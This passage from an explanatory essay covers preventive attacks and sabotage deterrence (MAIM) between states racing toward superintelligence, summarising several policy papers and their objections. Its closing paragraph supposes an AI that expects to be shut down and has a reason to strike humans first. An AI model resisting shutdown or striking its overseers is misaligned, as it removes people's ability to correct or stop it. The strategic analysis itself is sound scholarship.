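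Sinking a ship removes missiles it could have fired that day, whereas destroying a computing centre mostly removes power the rival would have had later, and leaves its missiles and submarines able to reply. Strategists call the second kind of attack preventive, because it aims to stop a rival from growing stronger. A pre-emptive attack, like those in the fleet game, tries to get ahead of a strike that the attacker believes is coming.

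*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two preventive attacks that were considered but never carried out. The United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage could keep the peace. Rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and because every state could expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

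The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with a rival's training data or models. The damage could pass for bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. If that failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Its last resort against the project itself would be to bomb the data centre. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

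To keep the threat from causing a wider war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear to one another, build centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services. States would also agree not to fortify their centres, much as American and Soviet leaders agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it, but states could deliberately improve both abilities.

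Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the proposal's threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The number of targets is probably a smaller obstacle than the other side's nuclear weapons. The first day of strikes on Iran showed that many targets can be hit quickly, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The objection is also weaker if the attacker wants to stop a single project, which might involve only a few sites.

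A state would also have to know when to attack, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why there may be none. An AI slightly ahead of rival systems may offer no decisive advantage, while one fifteen levels ahead might. If the lead grows in small steps, no single step is worth a war, and a rival could keep waiting until it was too late to act.

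Mazarr also fears that the threat would not hold back AI progress. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack, so states would have a reason to hurry. Each side would also watch the other with near paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the game, the threat itself would raise each side's estimate of p.

His deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on both sides being ready to attack first. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that cities were also vulnerable during the Cold War, and that the 1972 treaty kept them that way by design.

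If a state's hackers and missiles would survive an attack on its computing centres, the state can reply in kind, so the attacker gains nothing by going first and the centres resemble cities. If the AI running in the centres would carry out the reply, destroying them disarms the state, and they resemble bombers parked in the open. As states rely more on AI for cyberattack and defence, the centres become more like the bombers, and the standoff becomes less stable.

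This also explains the disagreement about fortification. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to get away with a surprise attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think even rumours of fortification could be dangerous. If both sides hardened their infrastructure, each would gain less from attacking, but if only one did, it would escape the threat of sabotage while its rival remained exposed. Because construction takes a long time, the rival would have both warning and a reason to attack early.

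Better computer security could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects could resist cyberattack, the standoff would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. They think that, for now, a rival could still catch up by theft instead of resorting to sabotage.

### Would a rival attack the leader?

A rival deciding whether to attack an AI leader has to compare a certain cost now with an uncertain loss later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things it may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A simple calculation multiplies the three chances:

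Expected loss from waiting = chance that all three are true × loss if they are

If the rival gives each of the three conditions an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Attacking is then worthwhile only if domination would be more than eight times as bad as the war, even if the attack is sure to stop the project. A war between nuclear powers could destroy both countries, so it is hard to think of a loss eight times worse. If the attack has only an even chance of working, domination would have to be 16 times as bad. But a rival that is 90 per cent sure of each condition would attack if domination were about 1.4 times as bad as the war. Analysts with moderately different beliefs can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the danger.

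Covert sabotage risks far smaller losses for the attacker than bombing does. If those losses are a fiftieth of what domination would bring, sabotage is worth trying even if it has only an even chance of working and the three chances above are also even. States are therefore much more likely to sabotage each other's AI projects than to bomb them. Root (2026) reaches a similar result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a game between the United States and China. If they play it once, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or a loss of control, could make cooperation worthwhile.

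Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders who have never dealt with a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side could believe it was likely to win.

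Leaders' beliefs may change faster than the technology. Mazarr reads most reports as showing that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and see no moment of great weakness approaching. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, the research institute where Guest works, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. But IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, because American security probably could not keep it out. If those doubts faded, China would probably know which American projects to worry about.

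*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a leader with better weapons has more to gain from attacking and less to fear from retaliation. In the fleet game, the side with the extra missiles was likewise the first with a motive to strike.

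The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the paper, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. War becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to them might increase the danger. Keeping them ignorant would only postpone the danger, because leaders who found out late would have less time to reach agreements with their rivals.

Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could lower the risk by showing that it would not use its advantage to threaten other states. A promise alone is weak, since an aggressive state could make the same promise and break it once it was dominant. To be credible, the promise would have to be one the leader would lose more by breaking than it would gain from domination. The leader's intentions may also change if new officials take over or power changes the current ones. Patell and Guest therefore look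 for measures that would make an attack difficult even for a leader that wanted one, and for other measures, such as writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules an AI follows.

Partial reassurance can still help. If the rival lowered its estimate of the chance that the leader would abuse its advantage from one in two to one in five, the combined chance in the example would fall from one in eight to one in 20. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose relying less on the leader's intentions. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, however the race turns out.

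The same fear could arise between people and an AI acting for itself. Rendall and colleagues describe people who worry that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Both might have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Schelling's main remedy is to make each side's forces safe from the other. That would be hard to apply here, because the AI's operators fear an AI that nobody could shut down.
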